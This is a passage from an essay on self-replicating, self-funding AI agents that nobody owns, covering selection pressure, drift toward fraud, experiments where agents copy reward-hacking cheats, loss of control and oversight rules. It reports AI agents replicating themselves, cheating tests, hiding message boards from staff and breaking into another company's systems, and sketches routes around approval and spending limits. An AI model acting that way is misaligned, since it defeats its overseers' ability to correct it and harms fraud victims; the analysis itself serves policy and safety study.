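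Hendrycks was thinking mainly of companies that compete to sell and use AI. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that this competition is closer to breeding than to evolution in the wild. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and can favor docile ones. Companies, customers and regulators do much the same when they keep obedient AI systems and discard the others. Airlines also compete fiercely, and flying became safer because passengers cared about safety.

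The reply works for products that companies sell, but a self-sustaining population has no breeder. Boudry and Friederich accept this, and write that superintelligent AIs could pose a grave danger to human societies if they ended up "going feral", reproducing on their own without human supervision. Both sides agree that selection is dangerous once nobody controls reproduction, but they disagree about how close that point is. It is also unclear how much selection could change agents that are copies of one another.

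### Do the copies differ enough?

Computers copy files almost perfectly. Boudry and Friederich treat most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because the viruses reproduce without varying. If a thousand agents run the same model with the same instructions, some will still do better than others, but only by luck, so their copies will not inherit the advantage.

In practice the copies would differ, mostly in the small text files that the framework gives to the model. A parent automaton writes its child's first instruction, and Spore.fun randomly changed some of each child's settings. Even a very small difference can be enough for selection to act on. The servers in the Delft simulation differed only in one inherited number, which set how cautious they were, and selection still favoured the less cautious lines. Selection also acted on a larger scale in Tierra, a simulated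 world from the 1990s in which small programs copied themselves with random errors and competed for memory and processor time. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Tierra produced parasites, and then parasites that lived off the parasites.

Any reluctance a model has to commit fraud comes from its training, and copying an agent leaves the model's weights unchanged. A lineage that stays with one model therefore keeps that reluctance, along with any bad habits. This safeguard lasts only until the lineage changes models, which an agent that buys inference can do by changing one setting. If the more scrupulous models earn less, lineages that switch away from them will grow faster, and they will lose the protection of the old model's training.

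Boudry thinks a desire for self-preservation has to come either from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection. At six days each, a thousand generations would take about 16 years. But a programmer can supply the goal on the first day. Automaton's framework already includes an instruction to look for revenue when an agent's balance falls. Selection would then only have to remove the agents that were bad at earning revenue, which takes far fewer generations than creating the goal from nothing.

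Attempts to control such a population also select for agents that are hard to control. Boudry quotes the scientists Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who compare imperfect containment to antibiotics because it removes the agents that are easy to remove and leaves the others to spread. He agrees, and Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), another version of his essay, illustrates how control can backfire with Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who splits an enchanted broom with an axe and gets two brooms.

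Researchers disagree about how soon this could begin. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting and have broken into machines to do so, which makes uncontrolled evolution possible. They cite experiments by Pan's and Air's teams, but Pan's team had planted the shutdown notice that led the agent to copy itself, and Air's team had told its agents to replicate. These experiments show that agents can copy themselves, which selection would require, but no population has yet started to evolve outside a laboratory.

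### When crime pays better than work

Selection would favor agents that earn more, because they could pay for more copies of themselves. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may discover that illegal work brings in much more than lawful work, and that even agents launched for harmless purposes may gradually drift towards it. Unlike ordinary malware, which does what its author wrote, an agent that sends phishing messages could track which ones get replies and write better ones.

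Dean Ball expects something similar in Hyperdimensional. If agents bid down the price of ordinary gig work until it barely covers their costs, he thinks they will look for higher margins, which crime sometimes offers. One of his examples is blackmail. An agent could cheaply search public and leaked data about many people for affairs and other secrets, which would be tedious for a human criminal. METR estimates, according to Longterm Wiki, that agents with 5% of the market in business email scams would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

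A simple model shows how quickly criminals could take over a mixed population. Suppose that an honest agent can afford a new copy every 30 days and a fraudulent one every 15 days, that copies stay in their parent's line of work, and that defenders remove both kinds at the same rate. If one agent in a hundred starts out fraudulent, half of them will be after

$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{\frac{1}{15} - \frac{1}{30}} \approx 138\ \text{days}$$

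The fraudulent share of the population shrinks if defenders' takedown rate for fraudulent agents exceeds their rate for honest ones by more than 0.033 a day. Removing all unowned agents at the same rate makes the population smaller but doesn't stop the fraudulent share from growing.

The model's assumption that fraud is twice as lucrative may not hold for agents. Fraudsters also compete with one another, and banks and police work against them. An agent that cannot find a paying customer may have just as much trouble finding a victim. Training also helps, because an agent that refuses to commit fraud will pass up the higher income. Qu and colleagues expect strong training of this kind to make drift less likely, but not to prevent it over long periods of financial pressure when nobody is checking.

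An agent would drift into crime most easily if it ran an open-weight model that someone had trained to stop refusing harmful requests. But a person who does that probably intends to commit crimes from the start. A dangerous population is therefore more likely to begin with deliberate criminal use than with an honest agent that gradually turns to crime.

### How conduct spreads without copying

Agents can also pick up bad conduct from one another, even when none are copied or shut down. The best evidence comes from 17 experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy a test, and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly.

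When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. These agents all ran on one OpenAI model, but Vaid found the same effect in the other OpenAI models tested and in two small open-weight models.

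An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still went on to cheat. Even when a cheat is rejected, the next agent can see code that passes the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. No work was labelled as accepted. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating stayed at 12%.

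The effect has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see that a cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid had planted the first cheat. The cheating also faded. When the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rule. Fresh agents that had only their predecessors' notes cheated 39% of the time if those predecessors had seen a cheat, and 32% of the time if they had not.

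In a self-sustaining population, a payment could have the same role as the accepted label. If one agent's fraud brings in money and the others can see this in a shared log, they may copy it, though nobody has tested this. The result with notes suggests that a child would not reliably inherit the habit from its parent's files. Agents that share a live record would be more likely to pick it up.

Boudry and Friederich see this kind of borrowing between agents as a reason to expect less natural selection among AIs, because it mixes their lines of descent. They are right about selection, but borrowing also spreads behavior faster than selection does. A profitable fraud could spread through a whole population before any honest agent ran out of money.

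Something like this may have happened among the OpenAI agents that left notes for one another before the Hugging Face break-in. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that bad behavior seems to have spread through the group, but that the strength of the effect is unclear because an agent would probably have found the message board only if it was already looking for ways to cheat.

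### After the launcher has gone

If Hugging Face wanted to sue over that break-in, it would know whom to sue. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* describes a short tether between the agents' actions and a company that answers for them, and asks what happens without one. It cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wonders what anyone could do to an agent that has no money to lose and no body to imprison. A self-sustaining agent does have money, and would stop running without it. But a fine deters only someone who expects it and changes their behavior in response, and an agent may do neither.

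Suppose two years after Ines launched her subtitlers, some of their descendants begin inserting advertisements for fake loans. A victim might trace them back to Ines and sue her for releasing them. A court could make her pay, but ordering her to stop the agents would achieve nothing, because she no longer controls them. Qu and colleagues add that the lawsuit gets harder with time, because the descendants have changed their methods so often that it is difficult to attribute the harm to anything Ines designed.

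The Foundation for American Innovation's *Polluting the Agentic Commons* describes a worse hypothetical case, in which a man sets a malicious bot on a woman. She moves house and changes her number, but the bot works out her new location from a selfie. The man comes to regret it, but by then the bot is running on thousands of computers and he cannot stop it. Human harassers get tired, lose their nerve or go to prison, but none of these would stop the bot.

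However, people have anonymously released computer worms for decades, and defenders clean up the infected machines without suing anyone. Most people who launch agents will also want to profit from them. If the agents pass part of their earnings back, as Qu and colleagues expect the early ones to do, the payments may lead investigators to someone they can question, and perhaps to someone who can still stop the agents.

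Accountability disappears completely only if the person who launches the agents wants nothing in return. Qu and colleagues doubt that the threat of a lawsuit would deter people who act from ideology or malice. Agents launched by such people would also be harder to cope with than older computer worms, because an agent can respond to its victims and choose new ones in ways its author never planned.

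### Jobs, computing power and hired people

A population that broke no laws could still take work from people. Qu and colleagues expect the greatest pressure on entry-level and mid-level remote programmers, whose tasks are easy to divide and whose results are easy to check. Agents can work at all hours, and adding another one costs little, so wages for this work could fall.

But companies' own agents will do the same to these programmers, and probably sooner, since a model company can run its agents more cheaply than an unowned agent can buy inference. A freelancer who loses a contract to an agent is no better off if that agent has an owner. Ownership does affect where the money goes, since a company's profits reach shareholders and the tax office, while an unowned agent spends its surplus on more computing power and copies. This hardly matters while the population is small. Even several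 thousand processors are a tiny share of what the large AI companies own, so unowned agents would not noticeably raise the price of computing for anyone else.

Hiring people could matter sooner. On a platform called RentAHuman, agents can already pay people to do physical tasks. Qu and colleagues find this troubling because agents would be using human labour to sustain themselves and grow, which reverses the purpose of AI. Some workers might not mind if they were paid. The practical danger is that hired people could open bank accounts or pass identity checks for agents, which would remove some of the main obstacles that unowned agents face now. Qu and colleagues also imagine an agent that sells drugs and recruits people to distribute them, and these people might never learn that they were working for software.

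Agents don't have to be very intelligent to gain this kind of influence. In a 2026 article, Karl Ulrich of the University of Pennsylvania describes three scenarios: coding agents that modify themselves, companion chatbots that seek resources from their users, and trading bots that operate through a legally registered company. He presents these as things that could happen, not as forecasts. The chatbots are the most difficult case, because lonely users would willingly pay for them and might fight any attempt to shut them down.

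### The case that most would be harmless

Most economic activity is honest. METR's figure implies that business email scams bring in several billion dollars a year, while the world economy produces more than $100 trillion. Lawful sellers get repeat customers and don't risk arrest. An agent good enough to support itself by selling its work would usually gain little from theft, which would turn banks, police and other agents against it. People with very different values trade peacefully every day for much the same reasons.

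Ball thinks some self-sovereign agents may contribute to society, and he compares them to plants, which make oxygen for people simply by living. Agents that worked for little more than their running costs would provide very cheap services. Good training might also last. A reader of Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs, whose ancestors people bred for friendliness, still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 would start from a similar position, judging by Vaid's results.

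The weakness of this argument is that unowned agents cannot take part in most of the honest economy. They are largely limited to customers who pay in cryptocurrency, and fraud may be a much larger share of the ways they can earn money than of the economy as a whole. People also stay honest partly because they have reputations to protect and can go to prison. Ball himself is very uncertain how much crime to expect, and thinks it depends partly on the incentives that laws and institutions create.

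Even if nearly all the agents were harmless, the few others could do most of the damage. Qu and colleagues make this point, citing early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which seemed marginal at first but had lasting effects.

### From nuisance to permanent loss of control

A small population with little income would mostly be a nuisance. It would produce spam, fake reviews and unexplained electricity bills, and computer owners would have to keep removing it from their machines. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one security companies already fight against computer viruses, with neither side winning for good. In January 2021, for example, police from several countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a criminal malware network, but it was back within a year. An arms race like this would still be expensive.

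To commit serious crime, the agents would need only a reliable income from fraud or extortion and enough skill at hiding to keep it. They would not need superhuman intelligence or any wish to harm people. The damage might resemble that of a large criminal gang, but police could not arrest the leaders, offer members a deal or wait for them to fall out.

Permanent loss of human control is much harder to reach. The agents would have to outdo defenders who had AI of their own and far more processors. They would also need supplies that people could not cut off. Processors fail, and people currently make the replacements, run the power stations and repair the data centres, so the agents would have to control machines that could do all this, or make people unable or unwilling to stop doing it for them. They would then have to keep their advantage permanently, despite the efforts of governments that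 by then took the threat seriously.

Boudry thinks this could happen only if a rogue AI improved itself so fast that nobody had time to respond. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. He acknowledges that humans have driven many large animals to extinction, but replies that feral AIs would have to compete with friendly ones, whereas mammoths had no such protection. This reply depends on the friendly AIs being at least as capable as the feral ones and remaining under control. Control can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

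People could also lose control of AI agents without a fight. Hendrycks suggests that agents could become so embedded in power grids, financial systems and people's private lives that switching them off would do too much damage. Useful agents could do this more easily than criminal ones, because customers would invite them in. So this could happen even if the population supported itself by trade, which is the best argument that it would be harmless.

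Ball considers a loss of control entirely possible if nobody acts, but does not think human extinction is likely. Müller and colleagues argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, governments should plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that such caution can also cause deaths, since fear of nuclear power led to more deaths from burning fossil fuels. He thinks a catastrophe is much less likely than Müller and colleagues do, but he endorses their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

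## Does the economy need AI agents that nobody owns?

Boudry's support for a ban on releasing self-replicating agents raises the question of what people would give up by having one. If ownerless agents, meaning agents that no person or organisation answers for, did valuable work that no other agent could do, a ban would be expensive, and a government might reasonably accept some risk to avoid it. The argument that a ban would be cheap runs as follows, though most writers supply only one or two of the steps:

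1. An AI agent's work has economic value only if some person wants the result.
2. That person, or a business that serves them, can pay for the computing power and answer for what the agent does.
3. How much an agent produces depends on its model, its tools and its computing power. Holding its own money and starting its own copies improve none of these.
4. Self-funding and self-copying therefore add only persistence: the agent keeps running when no person will pay for it or take responsibility for it.
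5. So forbidding ownerless agents costs the economy little.

Suppose Ines's customers want twice as many subtitles at weekends. She can rent more servers on Friday, start twenty more copies and shut them down on Monday. The copies do the same work whether she starts them or they start one another. But if customers lose interest, copies on Ines's account stop when she stops paying, while copies with their own wallets look for something else to do.

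The claim that someone can always pay for useful work and take responsibility for it is the weakest of the five. An agent might find a demand that no person has noticed, and so have no sponsor at first. But a person can send an agent to look for such demand, and has a reason to because she keeps the profit. She wouldn't need to be rich, since the agents in ClawWork's simulated office each started with $10. A harder exception is useful work that nobody dares to take responsibility for, and some of the objections below depend on it.

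### Autonomy and ownership

An agent's autonomy is how much it does without a person deciding, and it has an owner if somebody pays for it and is responsible for it. An agent that fixes a company's software overnight has a lot of autonomy and an owner. The Delft researchers' self-copying servers have little autonomy, because they follow fixed rules without any AI model, but nobody could tell them to stop if the researchers removed their own ability to update the code.

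Most of the well-known arguments against autonomous AI are about autonomy, so they apply just as much to agents with owners. Vitalik Buterin's reply to Automaton comes closest to an argument against ownerless agents in particular. On 19 February 2026, after Sigil Wen had announced an AI that earned its own existence, Buterin wrote on X that lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs is bad for the world. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reproduces the exchange. Feedback distance is roughly how far an agent's actions are from a person who sees the results and can correct them. While Ines runs the subtitlers, a customer who gets bad subtitles complains to her and she fixes the program. After she walks away, a complaint has no effect unless the customer also stops paying.

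Buterin thought that for now this distance produced "slop", content that solves no useful problem and isn't even much fun. Once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous, he expected the same distance to raise the risk of an irreversible bad outcome for humanity. He wanted people to use this period to choose AI's direction rather than speed it up. He added that Ethereum exists to set people free, and that it does them no good to create something else that acts freely while their own position stays the same or gets worse.

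He also denied that Automaton was sovereign, because it runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CryptoRank, he complained that Wen was encouraging people to think reliance on central companies "can be put in a corner and ignored". EtherWorld notes that giving an agent a wallet does not decentralise the model behind it.

The charge of slop fits some of the attempts so far, because agents funded by gifts, memecoins or bulk blog posts had little reason to be useful to anyone. It fits less well when an agent has paying customers, who can stop buying work they dislike, which is also feedback. But payments reflect only what the buyer thinks. If the subtitles carry advertisements for fake loans, the advertiser is happy to pay, and the viewers who lose money have nobody to complain to.

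*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Hugging Face, makes the broadest claim that autonomy is unnecessary. It reports "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents" and many foreseeable harms. The researchers collected statements about agents from research papers, marketing, industry surveys and news, sorted them under values such as privacy and efficiency, and considered what happens to each value as people hand over more control. Their scale has five levels, from programs in which the model's output has no effect on what happens next to ones in which the model writes and runs new code beyond any limits that people have set. They judged that risks to safety, security and privacy grow with each level. Helpfulness and efficiency can also grow, so they prefer semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some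 control.

This definition of full autonomy doesn't depend on who pays for the agent. A company's agent that writes and runs whatever code it likes counts as fully autonomous, while a self-funding agent with a short, fixed list of tools does not. The finding also looks weaker now for the agents it was about, since people use agents that write and run their own code because they find them useful. It is easier to defend for ownerless agents, since nobody has yet shown that they can do anything an owned agent couldn't.

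The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a fuller economic case. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) asks how much of AI's promise people would keep if they never built a system that combined high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. "We may lose surprisingly little", he answers. The world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, and he thinks they need better tools more than replacements. Some very useful tools are also narrow and need little computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that GPT-4 did. He concedes that cures for diseases will take longer to arrive this way, which he considers a real drawback. But people can still build the more powerful systems later, once they know how to do it safely.

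Aguirre objects to the combination of the three properties, so his argument also doesn't depend on who owns the system. He counts an auction-bidding bot among the least worrying kinds of AI because it is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. He does say elsewhere that people must be liable for harm because AI systems cannot be, and an ownerless agent would make that impossible. His argument for waiting also works better against ownerless agents than against the systems he had in mind. Doing without general autonomous AI might delay a cure for a disease, but it's hard to think of a cure that would need an ownerless agent. A government could also lift a ban on ownerless agents as soon as someone showed a need for them, but a population that had already spread would be hard to recall.

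In a Gulf Times column, Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, distinguishes AI advisers, which make recommendations to a person who then decides, from autonomous agents, which decide on the person's behalf. He prefers advisers, partly because people learn and find purpose by making decisions, and partly because autonomous agents would automate more jobs. He is also concerned about bargaining. Few human buyers hold out for the lowest possible price, since most lack the nerve and want to keep a good reputation, but a company could train its agent never to give way. If both sides had such agents, he thinks, negotiations would resemble a game of chicken in which two drivers speed towards each other and neither swerves.

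These agents all have owners. The ruthless negotiator is a problem because its owner profits from its ruthlessness, while an ownerless agent that has to take small jobs to cover its rent can hardly hold out for a better price. So if Acemoglu is right, his objection applies to far more than ownerless agents.

Autor and Manyika (2025) take a milder view in *A Better Way to Think About AI*. They object to automating a whole job when AI can do only part of it, and want tools that work alongside doctors, teachers and builders. They accept automation that works, such as a car's automatic gearbox.

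| Who | What they object to | Would having an owner answer the objection? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buterin | A long distance between AI and the people who could correct it | Partly, if the owner pays attention |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Agents that write and run code without limits | No |
| Aguirre | AI that is autonomous, general and highly intelligent at once | No |
| Acemoglu | Agents that decide for people | No |
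| Autor and Manyika | Automating whole jobs too early | No |

So only Buterin offers much direct support for the claim that ownerless agents in particular are unnecessary, and the others don't all agree with it. But the claim doesn't depend on their agreement, because someone who expects autonomous agents to do most of the world's work, and welcomes it, can still hold that each agent should have an owner.

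### What would an economy without agents lose?

The largest number on the other side of the argument comes from RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), which compares two hypothetical economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people do their work. In Agent World, AI agents can do any work at least as well as people can, and firms can run as many agents as their computing power allows. Agent World grows faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year. If forbidding ownerless agents reduced growth by anything like that much, it would be one of the most expensive laws ever passed.

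The two economies differ in what counts as labour. In Tool World, output $Y$ depends on physical capital $K$, such as buildings and machines, on the level of technology $A$, and on the number of human workers $L_H$:

$$Y_{\text{tool}} = K^{0.35}\,(A\,L_H)^{0.65}$$

In Agent World, AI agents join the workforce:

$$Y_{\text{agent}} = K^{0.35}\,\big[A\,(L_H + \omega L_{AI})\big]^{0.65}$$

$L_{AI}$ is the number of agents, and $\omega$ is the number of people whose work one agent can do. Sytsma varies $\omega$ between 1 and 10. If there were as many agents as human workers, and each did one person's work, labour would double. With the same machines and technology, this would multiply output by $2^{0.65}$, an increase of about 57%. Agents can also work as researchers, which makes technology improve faster. In Tool World, AI can only make human researchers more productive.

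Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, drawing the uncertain quantities at random each time. Tool World grew by an average of 2.0% a year and Agent World by 5.8%, though a few runs with explosive growth raised the Agent World average. The median gap between the two growth rates is 2.6 percentage points. By 2045, Agent World would be about 65% richer than Tool World at the median growth rates and more than three times as rich at the average rates. Tool World came out ahead in 2% of the runs.

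Sytsma presents the two worlds as the extremes of what is possible, not as forecasts. His result depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing can run, which he varies by a factor of a thousand because nobody knows it. He assumes that agents are safe and do what people want, that an agent can replace a human worker in any job, and that people who lose their jobs move smoothly to other activities. He acknowledges that studies of current AI suggest it complements human workers, in which case Agent World would grow much more slowly.

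A sceptic could accept all of Sytsma's assumptions and still deny that forbidding ownerless agents would mean losing the 3.8 points. Sytsma represents Tool World by setting $L_{AI}$ to zero, which removes every AI worker, including those that firms own and pay for. The equations don't distinguish owned agents from ownerless ones. In Agent World, firms create the agents by buying computing power, and what Sytsma calls self-replication is firms deploying agents at an increasing rate as computing gets cheaper. A law that forbade only ownerless agents would leave this economy in Agent World, with its extra growth intact.

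The same equations give a rough upper limit on what such a law might cost. Suppose again that there are as many agents as human workers and that one agent in a hundred has no owner. If a ban removes those agents and nobody replaces them, total labour falls by half a percent and output falls by about a third of one percent. The actual loss would be smaller, because somebody else would rent the processors. If an ownerless agent earns $350 a week on a processor that rents for $320, and the next customer would have paid almost $320, the economy loses roughly $30 a week. It loses nothing if an owned agent takes over the same work at the same cost.

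Most of the extra growth in Agent World also comes from research, which ownerless agents are badly placed to do. In the simulations, economies gain only a little when agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, and eventually pull far ahead when agents make up more than 90%. Research costs money long before it earns any, so it needs a patient sponsor. An agent that has to earn its rent every week cannot spend three years developing a battery that may not work.

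A defender of ownerless agents could still argue from the model that growth depends heavily on the share of income that society invests in computing, and that a self-copying population would invest nearly all of its surplus. But the sums would be tiny for a long time. A population that spent $100 million a year on processors would add less than 0.03% to the $360 billion a year that Sytsma gives for the world's spending on cloud infrastructure. It is also unclear how much people would gain. In a footnote, Sytsma admits that he treats everything agents produce as a benefit to people, and that this may be wrong if the returns go mainly to the AI systems themselves. The returns would go mainly to the AI systems if a population spent its surplus on more copies of itself. Measured output would grow, but people would receive only the work they had paid for.

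Sytsma also calculates that Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output to make up for the lost growth, depending on how much the planner dislikes risk. He considers this modest when the danger includes human extinction. The figure is for giving up every AI worker for twenty years, and ownerless agents would account for very little of it.

### Freedom from platforms

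Qu and colleagues argue that a developer can gain from making an agent independent. Platforms can suspend a deployed agent's accounts, limit its use of their services, or suddenly change their rules. An agent that doesn't depend on any one platform loses less when this happens, so its developer may expect to earn more in the long run.

The gain is real, but Ines could get most of it while still owning the agents. Suppose each hosting company closes her account once a year and takes two weeks to reopen it. With one host, her subtitlers are down for two weeks a year. If she keeps an up-to-date copy with a second host, and the two closures are independent, both accounts are closed at once for about 13 hours a year on average. She could protect herself against losing access to a company's model in the same way, by keeping an open-weight model ready. Using several accounts and suppliers and keeping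 good backups is ordinary business practice, and she could still repair the agents or switch them off.

If Ines also gives up ownership, she gains one more protection, because nobody can order her to stop the agents. This protection is weak if she has set them up to send her part of their earnings, since she still profits from them and a court could reasonably treat her as their owner. If she takes nothing, she gets no extra returns, so the argument from profit no longer applies.

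The best case for ownerless agents is useful work that somebody powerful wants to stop for bad reasons, because nobody can be forced to end it. The Delft researchers designed their fleet for this situation, so that no government or company could pressure it. But people can also resist censorship without ownerless agents. Volunteers in many countries run the machines of Tor, a network that hides which websites its users visit. Each machine has an operator, and the network keeps running when some of them quit. A ban on ownerless agents could prevent useful work where every possible volunteer was too frightened to take part. That is a small part of the economy, though it may matter a great deal to the people concerned.

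Xu's broader complaint is that agents remain sophisticated tools rather than participants in the economy if they cannot prove who they are without a human sponsor, or cannot hold and transfer money. An agent could have these abilities and still have a sponsor. A company can give its agent a wallet with a spending limit, let it pay suppliers and refund customers, and vouch for it when a seller asks who is buying. Xu's complaint is a reason to build better payment systems for agents, but it doesn't show that customers would get more or better work if the company disappeared. Xu also describes agents without a proper place in the economy as unmanageable entities in a legal vacuum, and removing their sponsors would enlarge that vacuum.

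### Speed

Another objection is that people slow agents down. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports Wen's version of this objection, that AI lacks permission and cannot act until a person tells it to. An economy that made every agent wait for instructions would look a lot like Tool World, where growth depends on the number of people and how fast they can work.

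But an owner doesn't have to give instructions at every step. Suppose Ines's agents complete 1,000 jobs a day. If she spent 30 seconds approving each one, approvals would take her more than eight hours a day. If she only set a budget, paid the bills and read a monthly statement, she might spend an hour or two a month. She owns the agents in both cases, so the delay comes from the approvals. A rule that somebody must own each agent would therefore slow agents down very little, though a rule that people must approve certain actions may slow them considerably.

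By the same reasoning, ownership guarantees little. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, cites a remark by the journalist Ezra Klein about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The agents posted hundreds of thousands of messages to one another on boards inside OpenAI's systems, and never asked the staff whether they minded. Helen Toner, whom Klein was interviewing, added that they didn't even tell the staff about the boards. OpenAI owned these agents and had every technical means of supervising them, yet the feedback distance was still very long. Ownership did at least let OpenAI eventually shut them down.

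Allowing owners to leave their agents alone for a month answers the objection about speed, but it weakens Buterin's argument a little. An agent with an owner can then be nearly as far from human correction as one without, except that its owner can come back.

### Cheap services

Ownerless agents might also give people cheap services, because they have no shareholders to pay and competition would push their prices down towards their running costs. Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents to make online work faster, easier to arrange and reliably available at any hour.

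Owned agents can work as fast and for as many hours as ownerless ones, because these advantages come from automating the work. They may also be cheaper, since a model company doesn't pay the retail price of inference to run its own agents. If the company kept its prices high, any small business could undercut it with an open-weight model, and that business would have an owner too.

An ownerless agent could also be cheaper because it leaves out costs that owners have to cover. If one subtitling job in 500 does $100 worth of damage, perhaps by mistranslating a safety instruction, the damage averages 20 cents a job. A business that expects to compensate its customers has to add that 20 cents to its price, along with tax and insurance. An agent that nobody can sue can leave it out, so its subtitles look 20 cents cheaper. This isn't a real saving, because the customers still bear the damage.

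This leaves services too unprofitable for any owner to offer, such as subtitles for a language with a few thousand speakers. An ownerless agent that charged only enough to cover its running costs might provide them, but so might a charity, a university or an enthusiast with a modest budget. The agent would also have no particular reason to stay in a poor market when it could earn more elsewhere. If it spent most of its time serving people who could barely pay, it would be the first to run out of money.

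### Unneeded agents may still appear

The argument holds up fairly well against these objections, with an exception for work that the powerful suppress. But it shows only that a ban would cost the economy little, not that people would obey it or that there would be few ownerless agents without it. Individual people, rather than the economy as a whole, decide what gets built, and the attempts so far show that some of them care more about running an experiment or making a point than about selling anything.

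Ownerless agents don't have to be useful to survive, either, because they can get income without providing anything of value to other people. A successful fraud can cover an agent's running costs, as can gifts and memecoin sales. Email spam, which the economy has never needed, has survived for decades on a tiny number of replies because sending another million messages costs almost nothing.

Millions of people could afford to start a population of ownerless agents. If each copy used one processor at a dollar an hour, ten copies would cost $1,680 for their first week. Even if all but one of these people thought such agents were pointless, that one person could still release ten.

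Some agents may lose their owners without anyone intending it. Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson made this point in an August 2026 essay on "untethered" agents, meaning agents whose actions nobody can usefully trace to an accountable person or institution. Broughel's *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* recounts their observation that thousands of hobbyists already run open-source bots on their own machines. An agent can become untethered if its creator dies or disappears, or if its official owner turns out to be a shell company with no assets and nobody behind it. If that agent has money in its own wallet and pays for its own server, it could keep working for months before anyone noticed that it had no owner.

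## Would human approval and auditable control prevent them?

An agent that has lost its owner can keep working because no one has to give it permission to continue. Rules on human oversight could require agents to wait or stop unless a person approves. Such rules should work well against populations that arise through carelessness or drift. Stopping someone who wants to release a population would also require help from the companies that supply it.

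### Ways of overseeing an agent

"Human oversight" covers several arrangements, which differ a good deal in what they can prevent.

Under an approval rule, often called a human in the loop, an agent cannot take certain actions until a person agrees. Normally the framework reads what the model has written and carries it out. With an approval rule, the framework first shows the proposed action to a person and waits for a decision.

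Supervision with a power to stop lets the agent act freely while a person watches. Ines might watch her subtitlers on a screen and shut them down if something looks wrong. This works only if she is looking and recognises the problem in time. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test but let it continue despite an alert.

In an after-the-fact audit, a person reads the record later, so the agent isn't slowed down and one person can cover many more actions. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, recommends giving users a record of everything an agent has done, but adds that actions reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. Ines can replace a bad subtitle file the next morning, but she may be unable to recall a copy of the agent running on a server she has no access to.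 Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy, so an agent audited every evening could produce several generations of copies before anyone read the record.

People who call for oversight in general terms often don't say which of these they mean. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) calls for "responsible human oversight" and defines a fully autonomous system as one that develops its own objectives without such oversight. Ines's subtitlers would never meet that definition if they kept pursuing the goal she gave them, even after spreading to a thousand servers. A rule meant to prevent self-sustaining populations therefore has to address what agents do, regardless of who chose their goal.

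### The actions that matter

Suppose the subtitlers together take 5,000 actions a day, such as opening a file, running a command or sending a message. If Ines spent 30 seconds approving each one, she would need about 42 hours a day. If only 20 needed her approval, it would take her ten minutes.

Five kinds of action matter most here:

| Action | What an agent could do if nobody had to approve it |
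| --- | --- |
| Making copies | Survive the loss of any one copy, and grow in number |
| Obtaining computing power | Run on machines its owner cannot switch off |
| Opening accounts, including wallets | Earn and keep money its owner cannot reach |
| Spending above a limit | Pay for copies, or hire people to do what it cannot |
| Changing its own code | Remove the approval rule itself |

On Qu and colleagues' ladder, an agent needs a wallet to fund itself (Level 2), copies and servers to spread (Level 3), and changes to its instructions or code to revise its methods (Level 4). It needs none of these to do a job such as subtitling videos.

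Requiring approval for each copy also limits growth. In the earlier example, 100 copies that nobody removed became about 18,000 in a month. If a person has to approve each new copy and approves at most 20 a day, there can be no more than 700 after a month. The limit holds even if the person never reads the requests, because each copy still needs a click. An "always allow" option would remove the limit, so a rule about copying should not permit it.

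A spending limit has to apply to the total that all copies of an agent spend in a day. If the limit is only $50 per payment, an agent can spend $1,960 in forty payments of $49.

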